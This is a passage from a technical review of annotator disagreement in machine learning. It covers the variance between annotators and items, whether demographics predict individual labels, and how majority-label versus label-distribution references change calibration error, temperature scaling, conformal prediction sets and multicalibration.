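If the task behaves as if each item had one correct label, most of the variance should be between items, because hard items confuse everyone. If the correct label depends on the annotator, variance between annotators and between annotator-judge pairs should be much larger than variance between items. The chance of acceptance was 91% with every effect at its average. The table shows how much that chance changes when one effect is a standard deviation below or above average.

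| Source of variation | Variance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |
| Annotator-judge pair | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better than a single truth. By their own criterion the result is mixed, since annotators and annotator-judge pairs together account for about a quarter as much variance as items do. Judges vary most, but the judge effect measures how strict someone is towards everyone's labels, and a strict judge and a lenient one may still agree on which label is best. The pair effect is the closest to a shared perspective, but it is small. It also includes four pairs in which annotators judged their own labels, which would produce some pair variance if people favour their own earlier answers.

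A more basic problem is that four annotators are too few to estimate the variance between judges well, although 500 items are enough to estimate the variance between items. Even if researchers knew exactly how strict each of the four was, a 95% interval for the variance among people in general would run from roughly 0.4 to more than 15. The data therefore cannot show whether judges usually vary more than items do.

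Two further analyses gave opposite results because they defined errors differently. One counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, and errors varied much more across items than across annotators (variances of 0.55 and 0.09). The other counted a label as an error if the annotator later rejected their own label and explanation, and errors varied widely across annotators (1.41) but hardly at all across items. Some of the four annotators therefore took back their answers more often than others, which could reflect differences in care or strictness as easily as differences in viewpoint.

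These analyses also did not measure situational noise, because nobody labelled an item twice. The two "trials" in the consensus analysis are two ways of scoring the same answer, one of which takes the explanation into account. Chew and colleagues describe their test as evidence for human label variation rather than proof, and note that people who learned from the same training examples could also be aligned.

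*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined the explanations in VariErr and found that annotators who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label. Annotators who chose different labels therefore tended to reason differently, which would be less likely if most label differences were slips.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tested whether a classifier could tell which of the four annotators had written a label and explanation. The researchers turned each annotation into a list of numbers and removed the part that resembled the sentence pair. Given one annotation, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged the lists from 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time, because averaging cancels what is specific to each item and leaves the person's habits.

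However, the habits include how people write. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used words such as "may" and "could" more often. Simple features like these identified the writer of a single annotation 50% of the time. A classifier can thus recognise an annotator without being able to predict how that person would label a new item. A model or an evaluator needs many items from a person to recognise that person's habits.

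### What demographics explain

A real difference between groups can be a poor guide to how any one person labels. Suppose two groups of 500 people mark 55% and 45% of comments as toxic on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people within each group. The gap is about eight times its standard error, so almost any statistical test would detect it. But group membership explains only 6% of the variance between people, and a random member of the lower group marks more comments as toxic than a random member of the higher group 36% of the time.

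Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warned against inferring individuals' labels from group averages and tested whether group membership improves predictions. They added a layer for each demographic group to a network designed by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. The data were toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, who each gave about 22. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. But the network had already learned from each person's own labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether group membership helps predict the labels of people who aren't in the training data.

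In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators across five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some received an ID number, and some received both. For annotators in the training data, demographics slightly improved predictions of their labels, and IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, predictions using demographics were hardly better than those using the text alone.

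The small gain for known annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, whose description worked like an ID. Annotators with common profiles showed no consistent gain. This supports the suspicion that the detailed descriptions Fleisig and colleagues used also worked like IDs, since most of them identified one person. However, Fleisig and colleagues found that IDs made predictions worse, and it is unclear why the two experiments conflict. IDs also brought the Llama model's predictions closer to the actual distribution of ratings on texts that divided annotators. All the annotators were in the United States, so the results may not extend to differences between countries.

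Other researchers report clear group effects. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied polarisation, which is high when ratings form two separate peaks. If gender explains why a comment is polarising, ratings from women alone and from men alone should be less polarised than ratings from random groups of the same size. They tested four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. At least one racial group differed significantly from random groups in three of the datasets, and men and women did in two. They conclude that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation.

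The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, the values in the larger part of DICES were only 0.03 for men and −0.03 for women. For African American raters, the value was −0.04 in one part of DICES and 0.09 in the other. The sign is also hard to interpret, because the formula gives positive values to groups that are more polarised internally than random ones, while the accompanying text describes positive values as disagreement with other groups. The significance test compares each value with the average of many random groupings, so adding more groupings can make even tiny differences significant.

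Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report that some comments remain polarised no matter how the annotators are grouped. But their measure is zero whenever any three annotators give the same rating. This is almost certain with 70 annotators and much less likely with five, so the result probably reflects the number of ratings more than any property of the comments.

Studies disagree about the effect of demographics partly because they use different statistical models. *Who and What?* fitted multilevel models to several datasets, with a separate effect for each annotator and each item. In POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect of its own. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found demographic effects, but its model did not account for differences between individual annotators.

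Leaving those effects out treats 50 labels from one person as if they came from 50 people. If a fifth of the variance is between people, 50 labels from one person give about as much information on their group's average as five labels from different people. Without those effects in the model, a few unusually strict annotators can look like a group difference. However, the models in *Who and What?* shrink small effects towards zero, so an effect they don't find may be small rather than absent.

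Some combinations of annotator and text did have clear effects. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' offensiveness ratings more than younger annotators', and men and women responded differently to texts that named many people. An average over all texts can hide such effects, especially if two groups differ in opposite directions on different topics. The large racial gap on the chatbot's reply about lynching is consistent with this. To learn whether groups need separate distributions, an evaluator should therefore look at the content on which the groups are likely to differ.

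### Which annotators are predicted well

Models that predict individuals' ratings do not predict everyone equally well. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets. They related the error for each annotator to how often that person disagreed with others and how few labels that person had given. They measured error as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range.

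Annotators who disagreed more were harder to predict. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in error (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), equivalent to adding 0.4 to the mean squared error on a 1-to-5 scale. Having fewer labels from a person made no significant difference (0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003).

The first result has two possible explanations. Dissenters may have stable views that the methods fail to learn, perhaps because predictions are drawn towards the average. Or they may answer inconsistently, in which case no method could predict their answers well. Lowmanstone and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations without knowing how often each person would repeat an answer.

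The second result seems to favour inconsistency as the explanation, since more labels should help a model learn a stable view. But the analysis estimated a single effect of label count across all annotators, so it could have missed a benefit for dissenters. It also compared different people instead of removing labels from the same person, so it cannot show that collecting more labels from each person wouldn't help.

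### Data that would separate the explanations

To distinguish people's stable views from inconsistent labeling, researchers need many people to label the same items more than once. Existing datasets meet some of these requirements but not all.

| Dataset | Annotators | People per item | Same people label again |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | 4 | 4 | No, but they review the labels |
| Four-task relabelling experiment | 16 | 16 | Yes, once |
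| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262 | About 9 | No |
| DICES | 252 | 60 to 104 | No |

Annotators' severity can be compared when they label the same items, as in the Rasch model. Having each person label the same item more than once separates a lasting reading of it from noise, provided the rounds are far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. The number of annotators determines how well the results generalise. With 100 annotators instead of four, the 95% interval for the variance between people would narrow to about 0.8–1.35 times the estimate, if each person's tendency were known exactly.

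Such a dataset need not be large. One hundred people who label 50 items twice produce 10,000 labels, about 2% of the number in ChaosNLI. If researchers also recorded demographics and attitudes and chose items on which groups might differ, they could check how much of the stable variation is between groups. They would still need to find out which stable differences are mistakes. They could clarify the instructions and then add a review like VariErr's, since clarification should remove misreadings but not differences in values.

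## How the choice of reference changes measured calibration

Suppose 60% of the labels in a bin of comments are "toxic" and every comment has a "toxic" majority. If an evaluator scores predictions against majority labels, the outcome is always "toxic", so a calibrated model would give these comments a probability of 1.00. If the evaluator uses the label distribution, the target is 0.60. Another evaluator might believe that each comment has a latent true label, and that annotators mislabel 20% of toxic comments and 20% of acceptable ones. Correcting the 60% for these errors, as Hanada and Futami do, gives a target of (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.67. The table shows the calibration error of a model that gives every comment 0.6 and a model that gives every comment 1.0.

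| Reference | Target | Error of the model that gives 0.6 | Error of the model that gives 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Label distribution | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Latent true label | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The target of 0.67 does not suit these comments. It implies that a third of them are acceptable, but a majority of annotators called each one toxic, so annotators must have mislabelled the acceptable comments more than half the time instead of the assumed 20%. If the assumed error rates were right and each comment had many labels, two thirds of the comments would have about 80% "toxic" labels and the rest about 20%. The overall share would still be 60%, but majority labels would give the same target of 0.67. The share for a whole bin therefore can't show whether an error model is plausible, and an evaluator has to check how annotators split on individual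 comments.

### Scoring against drawn labels

An evaluator can keep the ECE formula and change only the reference. Tao and colleagues pick one annotator's label at random for each item, compute ECE with 15 bins, and average the result over 100 draws. They call the drawn label the "true label", but it is one person's answer, not the latent true label of the Dawid-Skene model. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) compares the average prediction in each bin with the average soft label, without drawing labels. With many items the two methods give almost the same result, because the share of "toxic" among the drawn labels approaches the average share of annotators who chose it.

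In one of Leznik's simulations, a model gives the exact probability of each outcome, so its error against those probabilities is 0. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.115 against labels made by rounding each probability to 0 or 1, with either 500 or 10,000 items. More data cannot reduce this error, because the error equals the average probability of the less likely label. Baan and colleagues' perfect predictor had a high ECE for the same reason.

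Leznik concludes that ECE is the wrong measure whenever labels are probabilities, partly because a forecast of 0.51 is about 0.5 away from any single outcome. But ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before computing the gap. The error in the simulation comes from rounding the probabilities to single labels, and it would almost vanish if enough labels were drawn from those probabilities instead.

The two references can rank real models in opposite orders. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained the language model DeBERTa on 2,179 ChaosNLI sentence pairs, once with majority labels and once with the share of the 100 annotators who chose each label. The error against the label distribution compares, for each label, the average predicted probability in each bin with the average annotator share.

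| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE against majority labels | Error against the label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Soft | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 |

The two models choose the majority label about equally often, but one appears about three times as badly calibrated as the other, and which one depends on the reference the evaluator uses. The results on CIFAR-10N likewise reversed depending on whether the reference was the workers' votes or the original labels.

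### Why majority labels make the fitted temperature too low

Recalibration can increase the error against one reference while it reduces the error against another. Tao and colleagues showed this with simulated data in three clusters. In the two outer clusters, annotators always agree. In the middle cluster, 70% choose one label and 30% choose another, so every point there has the same majority label. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then recalibrated it with three standard methods fitted to the same kind of label. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

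| Recalibration | Against majority labels | Against drawn labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 6.26 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11 | 9.64 |
| Platt scaling | 0.68 | 9.70 |
| Fixed bins | 1.32 | 9.65 |

All three methods reduced the error against majority labels, so an evaluator who had only those labels would have seen an improvement. But the methods also raised the error against drawn labels by about half. If the clusters are equally large, a network that gave every majority label a probability of 1 would be 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the data points, for an error of 10% against drawn labels. Recalibration brought the network close to that.

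Temperature scaling gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. The table illustrates why, using the cross-entropy penalty at four temperatures for an example item. On this item, 70% of annotators chose the majority label, and the model has logits of 2 for that label and 0 for the other.

| Temperature | Probability of the majority label | Penalty with the majority label | Average penalty with a drawn label |
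|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 2.36 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

When the model's top label matches the majority label, scoring against the majority label always favors a lower temperature. Scoring against labels drawn from the annotators gives the lowest penalty at a temperature of 2.36, where the model's probability equals the share of annotators who chose that label. When a temperature is fitted to majority labels, only the items the model gets wrong keep it from falling to zero, because confident wrong answers are penalized heavily. The fitted temperature therefore depends on how often the model misses the majority label and how confident it is when it does. It does not reflect how much people disagree on the items the model gets right.

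Tao and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to the label distribution when the model's probability for the majority label is above the share of annotators who chose it. Both temperatures can be above 1. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with label distributions. For DeBERTa on ChaosNLI, the temperatures were 3.81 and 5.28. In such cases, ordinary temperature scaling reduces the model's overconfidence, but not enough.

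They also prove that the error on individual items grows with annotators' disagreement if the model is equally confident on disputed and undisputed items. After temperature scaling with majority labels, the error did grow with disagreement in all three cases they plotted. Lower confidence on disputed items would bring an overconfident model closer to the shares of annotators who chose each label and so slow this growth, although they suggest it would make the growth even faster.

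### Results on photographs and sentence pairs

Tao and colleagues then tested recalibration on human labels. They fitted each method on half of CIFAR-10H or ChaosNLI and evaluated it on the other half, without retraining the models. ResNet-50 and ViT classified the photographs, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa classified the sentence pairs. Besides temperature scaling, they used Dirichlet calibration, which lets every logit influence every label's probability and has 110 parameters for ten labels. The table gives ECE against drawn labels in percentage points.

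| Method | Labels used for fitting | ResNet-50 | ViT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature scaling | Label distribution | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature scaling | One drawn label per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
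| Dirichlet calibration | Label distribution | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Temperature scaling | Smoothed majority | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

Fitting to the label distribution predictably reduces the error against labels drawn from it, so the comparison of methods is more informative. With majority labels, Dirichlet calibration did slightly worse than temperature scaling on all four models, despite its many extra parameters. With label distributions, it cut the error by 71% to 84% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. A method that predicts a separate temperature for each item also failed to help when Tao and colleagues fitted it to majority labels. The labels, not a lack of flexibility, therefore limited these methods.

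One drawn label per item was enough to fit the temperature. A single label is a poor estimate of an item's label distribution, but the method estimates only one number from thousands of items, so the errors in individual labels average out. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 images were enough to bring the error below 2%. Developers with one label per item can therefore fit a temperature to the label distribution, as long as a randomly chosen annotator gives each label. A majority vote of several labels would discard information needed for the fit.

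Many published datasets contain only majority labels, and for these Tao and colleagues propose smoothing the labels before fitting the temperature. Their method calculates how far the model's probability for the majority label falls short of 1 on average. It then takes that much probability from the majority label and divides it equally among all labels, including the majority label. If the model gives the majority label 0.8 on average and there are three labels, the target becomes 0.87 for the majority label and 0.07 for each of the others. This cut the error by 47% to 77% on the four models in the table.

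However, the amount of smoothing is a guess, because it is based on the model's uncertainty and not on the annotators'. It works when the two happen to be similar. Smoothing by a fixed 10% instead reduced RoBERTa's error from 10.55 to 6.46 points but raised ResNet-50's from 3.90 to 7.44 in the same comparison. Without labels from individual annotators, a developer could not tell whether the error had fallen or risen.

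Readers who treat the majority label as correct can take these results as evidence that fitting to the label distribution makes models underconfident. Tao and colleagues accept that calibrating to the label distribution conflicts with calibrating to majority labels. They suggest that developers who need calibration to majority labels could fit to the label distribution first and then apply ordinary temperature scaling. If both steps are temperature scaling, the second undoes the first. Dividing the logits by two numbers in turn is the same as dividing them once by the product, so the second fit would restore the temperature that suits the majority labels.

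### Simulated dermatologists

Tao and colleagues report even larger errors on two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. Ordinary temperature scaling left an ECE of 17 to 25 points against drawn labels, and Dirichlet calibration with label distributions reduced it to between 3 and 8 points. The researchers simulated these labels rather than collecting them from dermatologists, with nine annotators per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. For ISIC 2019 they used a table of how often dermatologists might confuse each pair of conditions, and took its average agreement of 75% from a study of real readers.

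In this simulation, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's consensus diagnosis. An obvious melanoma and a barely recognisable one have the same label distribution, which gives "melanoma" 73% and an ordinary mole 14%. The results therefore cannot show whether the methods work when some images are more ambiguous than others. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against relying on the absolute size of the errors.

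The simulation is a Dawid-Skene model, in which annotators report a known label with errors. Under the latent-truth view, the consensus diagnosis is the correct reference for these data, and a model that matches the simulated annotators has learned to reproduce their mistakes. The experiment would then support fitting to the consensus labels. Smoothing majority labels can also set the temperature too high. For one of the ISIC 2019 models, it gave a temperature of 3.98, when 2.68 suited the label distribution, and reduced the error only from 17.0 to 15.5 points.

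### Nine more models

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to label distributions for nine combinations of model and dataset. Fitting to majority labels always gave a worse Brier score against the label distribution. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 for three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, 0.045 to 0.053 for three language models on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, and 0.074 to 0.134 for the same kinds of model on the MNLI part. The temperatures fitted to label distributions were 1.26 to 3.48 times as high. Isotonic regression, which replaces temperature scaling with a flexible rising curve for each label, showed similar gaps.

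The direction of these gaps was almost certain in advance, because Dogah chose the comparison temperature to minimise the Brier score used for the evaluation, on half of the same test set. Only the size of the gaps is informative, and for the language models it probably overstates the effect of the labels. If the labels were the only difference, the temperature fitted to majority labels should do better when scored against majority labels, but it did worse in five of the six language cases. For one model on the MNLI part, ECE against majority labels was 0.241 with the temperature fitted to majority labels and 0.041 with the one fitted to label distributions.

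A likely explanation is that the majority-label temperatures came from ordinary sentence pairs, which are easier than the ones Nie and colleagues selected for ChaosNLI. The gaps would then reflect differences in both the labels and the sentence pairs. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting both kinds of temperature on the same pairs.

Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size on CIFAR-10H and on the SNLI pairs. The increases are small, and the order reverses on the MNLI pairs. On the SNLI pairs, the largest model was right 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest, so differences in accuracy could explain the pattern just as well as size.

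### Prediction sets that leave out experts' answers

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a set of labels, such as three possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the correct label with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. A developer first finds the probability that the model gives to the correct label of each held-out item. With 99 items and a target coverage of 90%, the tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold. The set for a new item then contains every label that the model gives at least that probability.

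The guarantee holds even for a poor model, as long as the held-out items and the new item are exchangeable. But it applies only to the kind of label the developer treated as correct. If annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of "toxic" on every comment, a set containing only "toxic" covers 100% of majority labels but only 60% of individual annotators' labels.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured this gap for a model that chose among 419 skin conditions. For each of 1,949 cases, dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered possible by plausibility. The researchers gave a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. They then added up the weights for each condition and scaled the totals for each case to sum to 1. They built prediction sets with a target coverage of 73%, using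 the condition with the highest weight as the correct label. The sets reached the target for those labels but contained only 62% of the experts' total weight. In one case, the set left out melanoma, which experts had listed.

To correct this, Stutz and colleagues drew ten labels for each held-out case in proportion to the experts' weights and set the threshold from those labels. Average coverage of the experts' weight rose to 73%. The average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions, so the sets calibrated on majority labels had looked more informative than they should have.

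The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. The usual guarantee of 73% holds with one drawn label per case. With several, the ten copies of a held-out case are no longer exchangeable with a new case, so the proof guarantees only 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 46%. Stutz and colleagues restore almost the full guarantee by reserving part of the held-out data for a further correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead proposes e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid when averaged over several labels.

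The larger sets cover more of the experts' opinions but may still miss the patient's actual condition. If some dermatologists misread an image, the sets include their errors. Establishing the condition would often require invasive tests. The method also depends on label distributions that reflect how ambiguous each item is. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that annotators' behaviour had reduced the differences between the label distributions of ambiguous galaxies. The resulting sets may have been too small even though the researchers drew labels as Stutz and colleagues recommend.

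### Correct on average and wrong on every item

ECE against drawn labels compares averages over bins, so a model can have a low ECE without predicting how annotators divide on any particular item. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The group may consist of one subgroup in which every patient has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

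Suppose every annotator calls the same half of the comments in a bin toxic, and 20% of annotators call each of the other comments toxic. On average, 60% of annotators call a comment toxic. A model that predicts 0.6 for every comment has an ECE of zero against enough labels drawn from these annotators, but its prediction is 0.4 below the annotators' share for half the comments and 0.4 above it for the rest.

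A proper scoring rule detects these errors, because the expected score has three parts:

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the average share among items with the same prediction. Grouping loss measures how much the shares vary among those items. Irreducible loss is the loss that remains when a model predicts every item's label distribution exactly. With the Brier score, the model that gives every comment 0.6 has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.32 and an irreducible loss of 0.16, for a total of 0.48. A model that gives 1.0 to the first half of the comments and 0.2 to the second would score 0.16, although both models have an ECE of 0.

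When each item has only one label, nobody can observe how the shares vary. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing items with similar predictions into regions and comparing the average labels across regions. They found grouping loss in modern image and language models, especially on data unlike the training data. With datasets such as ChaosNLI, an evaluator can check more directly by comparing each prediction with the observed share.

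Tao and colleagues measured calibration on ChaosNLI after ordinary temperature scaling. The average gap on individual sentence pairs was 19 to 25 points, depending on how much annotators disagreed, while the ECE against drawn labels was about 11 points.

Another of their results shows that choosing a method by ECE alone can favor one with a worse Brier score. They used isotonic regression to replace the model's confidence in its top label with the average share of annotators who chose that label, among items with similar confidence. For DeBERTa this gave an ECE of 2.15, lower than any DeBERTa figure in the results table above. But its Brier score was 0.554, compared with 0.529 for temperature scaling with label distributions and 0.549 for temperature scaling with majority labels. These scores are too high to be squared distances from the label distribution, so they were probably computed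 against labels drawn from that distribution, which would add the same amount to every method's score.

Kohli splits the Brier score, measured against the label distribution, in a similar way. The score is roughly the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus 0.247. Resolution measures how well a model's predictions separate pairs with different label shares, and 0.247 is the variance of those shares across pairs. The first row of the table is for a hypothetical model that predicts the average share of each label for every pair, and the other rows are Kohli's measurements. To smooth the labels, Kohli took 30% of the probability from the majority label on every pair and spread it equally over all labels.

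| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shares for every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.247 |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Trained on smoothed majority labels | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| Trained on soft labels | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.079 |

The hypothetical model has the lowest calibration error in the table and the worst Brier score. Smoothing removed almost two thirds of the calibration error but barely changed the resolution, because it gives every pair the same amount of uncertainty. Only training on soft labels noticeably improved the model's ability to identify the pairs that people interpret differently.

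## Whether one prediction can be calibrated to groups that disagree

A model trained on label distributions still gives one forecast per item, and one number cannot match two groups that answer differently. Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B would call a comment toxic. A forecast of 0.8 is right for A but 0.5 too high for B. Lowering it to 0.3 makes it right for B but 0.5 too low for A. Any forecast in between is wrong for both groups, and the two errors add up to 0.5.

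### The error that no single forecast can remove

Let q be the forecast, w_g the share of annotators who belong to group g, and p_g the share of that group who choose the label. The pooled share is p̄ = Σ_g w_g p_g. The forecast's error for one group has two parts:

q − p_g = (q − p̄) + (p̄ − p_g)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the groups gives

Σ_g w_g (q − p_g)² = (q − p̄)² + Σ_g w_g (p_g − p̄)²

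The product of the two parts drops out because the differences p̄ − p_g average to zero. Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast. The second is the variance between groups, which remains even if the model predicts the pooled share exactly.

If A makes up 60% of the annotators, the pooled share for the comment is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The variance between groups is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.060. In a pool with 30% from A and 70% from B, the pooled share is 0.45, so the majority label changes from "toxic" to "acceptable". The table shows the loss for three forecasts in each pool.

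| Forecast | Error for A | Error for B | Average squared error, 60% A | Average squared error, 30% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 too low | 0.30 too high | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 too low | 0.25 too high | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 too low | 0.15 too high | 0.083 | 0.053 |

The pooled share has the lowest average error in its own pool, but it puts the larger error on the smaller group. An evaluator who wants equal errors would choose 0.55, which costs little extra here. (The Brier score counts both labels, so it doubles the squared errors in the table.)

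Suppose a second comment has the opposite pattern, with 30% of A and 80% of B calling it toxic. A model that gives both comments 0.55 is off by 0.25 for each group on each comment, but its ECE is zero for both groups because each group's average across the two comments is also 0.55. Measuring ECE separately for each group therefore detects when one group gives a label more often overall, but it can miss disagreement about which items deserve the label.

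### Groups of annotators and groups of items

Multicalibration requires one model to be calibrated for many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will repay a mortgage. A lender's model can be calibrated for a whole community by giving every member the community's average chance of repayment, which harms the members most likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in a large collection, including small and overlapping groups.

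Requiring calibration for every group of loan applicants creates no conflict, because each applicant has one true probability of repaying, whichever groups they belong to. A model that predicted those probabilities would be calibrated for every group. When the groups consist of annotators, the same comment might have a 0.8 probability of receiving a given label from group A and a 0.3 probability from group B. Raising a forecast that lies between these values then makes it better for group A but worse for group B.

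Recent work on multicalibration also groups items. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses medical questions as an example of a group, and *MCGrad* (2025) defines groups as sets of inputs that may overlap. A toxicity model could be multicalibrated to the pooled shares for comments about religion, gender and sport, and still give 0.60 to the comment A and B disagree on.

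Developers can apply multicalibration to annotators by treating each pair of a comment and an annotator as a separate case with its own probability. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require group membership to be computable from the data about each case, so the model's input must include who is judging. The model then gives A and B different forecasts, as the models of groups and individuals do.

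### How close one shared model gets

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how well a single prediction can match raters who disagree. Five online workers had rated each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The main experiments used the 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity. All five workers chose the same severity for only 4.1% of these comments.

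The researchers trained DeBERTa on majority labels and recalibrated it in several ways. They also trained a version on the label distributions. The table gives Brier scores against the shares of mild, moderate and severe labels. Even a perfect forecast would score about 0.069, the sampling-noise floor, because five labels are only a sample of annotators' opinions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the first score and this floor each method closes.

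| Method | Brier score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Majority training only | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Temperature fitted to label distributions | 0.161 | 59% |
| Dirichlet calibration fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training and Dirichlet calibration with label distributions | 0.137 | 70% |

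Correcting overconfidence covered half of the distance and required no information about how annotators divided. Bisharat and colleagues credit most of the remaining gain from label distributions to the flexibility of Dirichlet calibration, which has 12 parameters for three labels. Judging by the table, the labels seem to matter about as much as the flexibility. Switching from majority labels to label distributions covers about 9 more points with either method, and switching from temperature scaling to Dirichlet calibration covers about 8 with either kind of label.

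Retraining on label distributions added little. Without recalibration, the retrained model scored 0.155, worse than the recalibrated majority-trained model. The small gain from retraining seems real, since it persisted when the researchers scored both models against a label they had withheld from training and calibration. But it did not extend to the 487 comments with a "severe" majority, which a moderator most needs to catch. Recalibration worked almost as well with one label per comment as with all five, as Tao and colleagues found for temperature scaling.

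Recalibration helps more on some datasets than on others. Temperature scaling covered 63% of the distance to the floor on a dataset about irony and 27% on one about abuse of chatbots. Dirichlet calibration with label distributions did no better on the irony dataset and covered only 22% on the abuse dataset. Bisharat and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped most where the original model was most overconfident.

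### Men's and women's judgments of irony

The Instagram data do not record who gave each label, so Bisharat and colleagues used the irony dataset to compare groups. For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues had asked 39 men and 35 women whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. Men chose "ironic" 32.3% of the time and women 30.4%, but the men's majority label differed from the women's on 26% of the replies. The table shows each model's Brier score against each group's label distribution.

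| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same model after recalibration to label distributions | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Training on label distributions improved the score over the recalibrated model's by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women, both significant differences. The gap between men and women was 0.037 for the recalibrated model and 0.038 for the distribution-trained one. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a shared model gives one distribution per reply and so cannot represent men's and women's judgments separately.

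This explains why both groups have some error, but not why women have more. When two groups are equally large, the pooled share is halfway between them on every item, so a model that predicts it has the same error for both. EPIC has almost as many women as men, so disagreement between them could produce a gap this large only if the model's own errors moved its predictions closer to the men's answers.

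The number of labels could also explain part of the gap. Each reply has 4.72 labels on average, about 2.5 from men and 2.2 from women. The fewer labels a group has, the more its observed shares vary by chance, and the higher its sampling-noise floor. Two EPIC annotators disagree about a reply roughly a third of the time. At that rate, a perfect forecast would score about 0.14 against the men's labels and 0.15 against the women's. The difference, about 0.016 before rounding, is a little under half of the observed gap. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that sparser or more dispersed labels raise a group's floor, and recommend measuring each group's error relative to its own floor.

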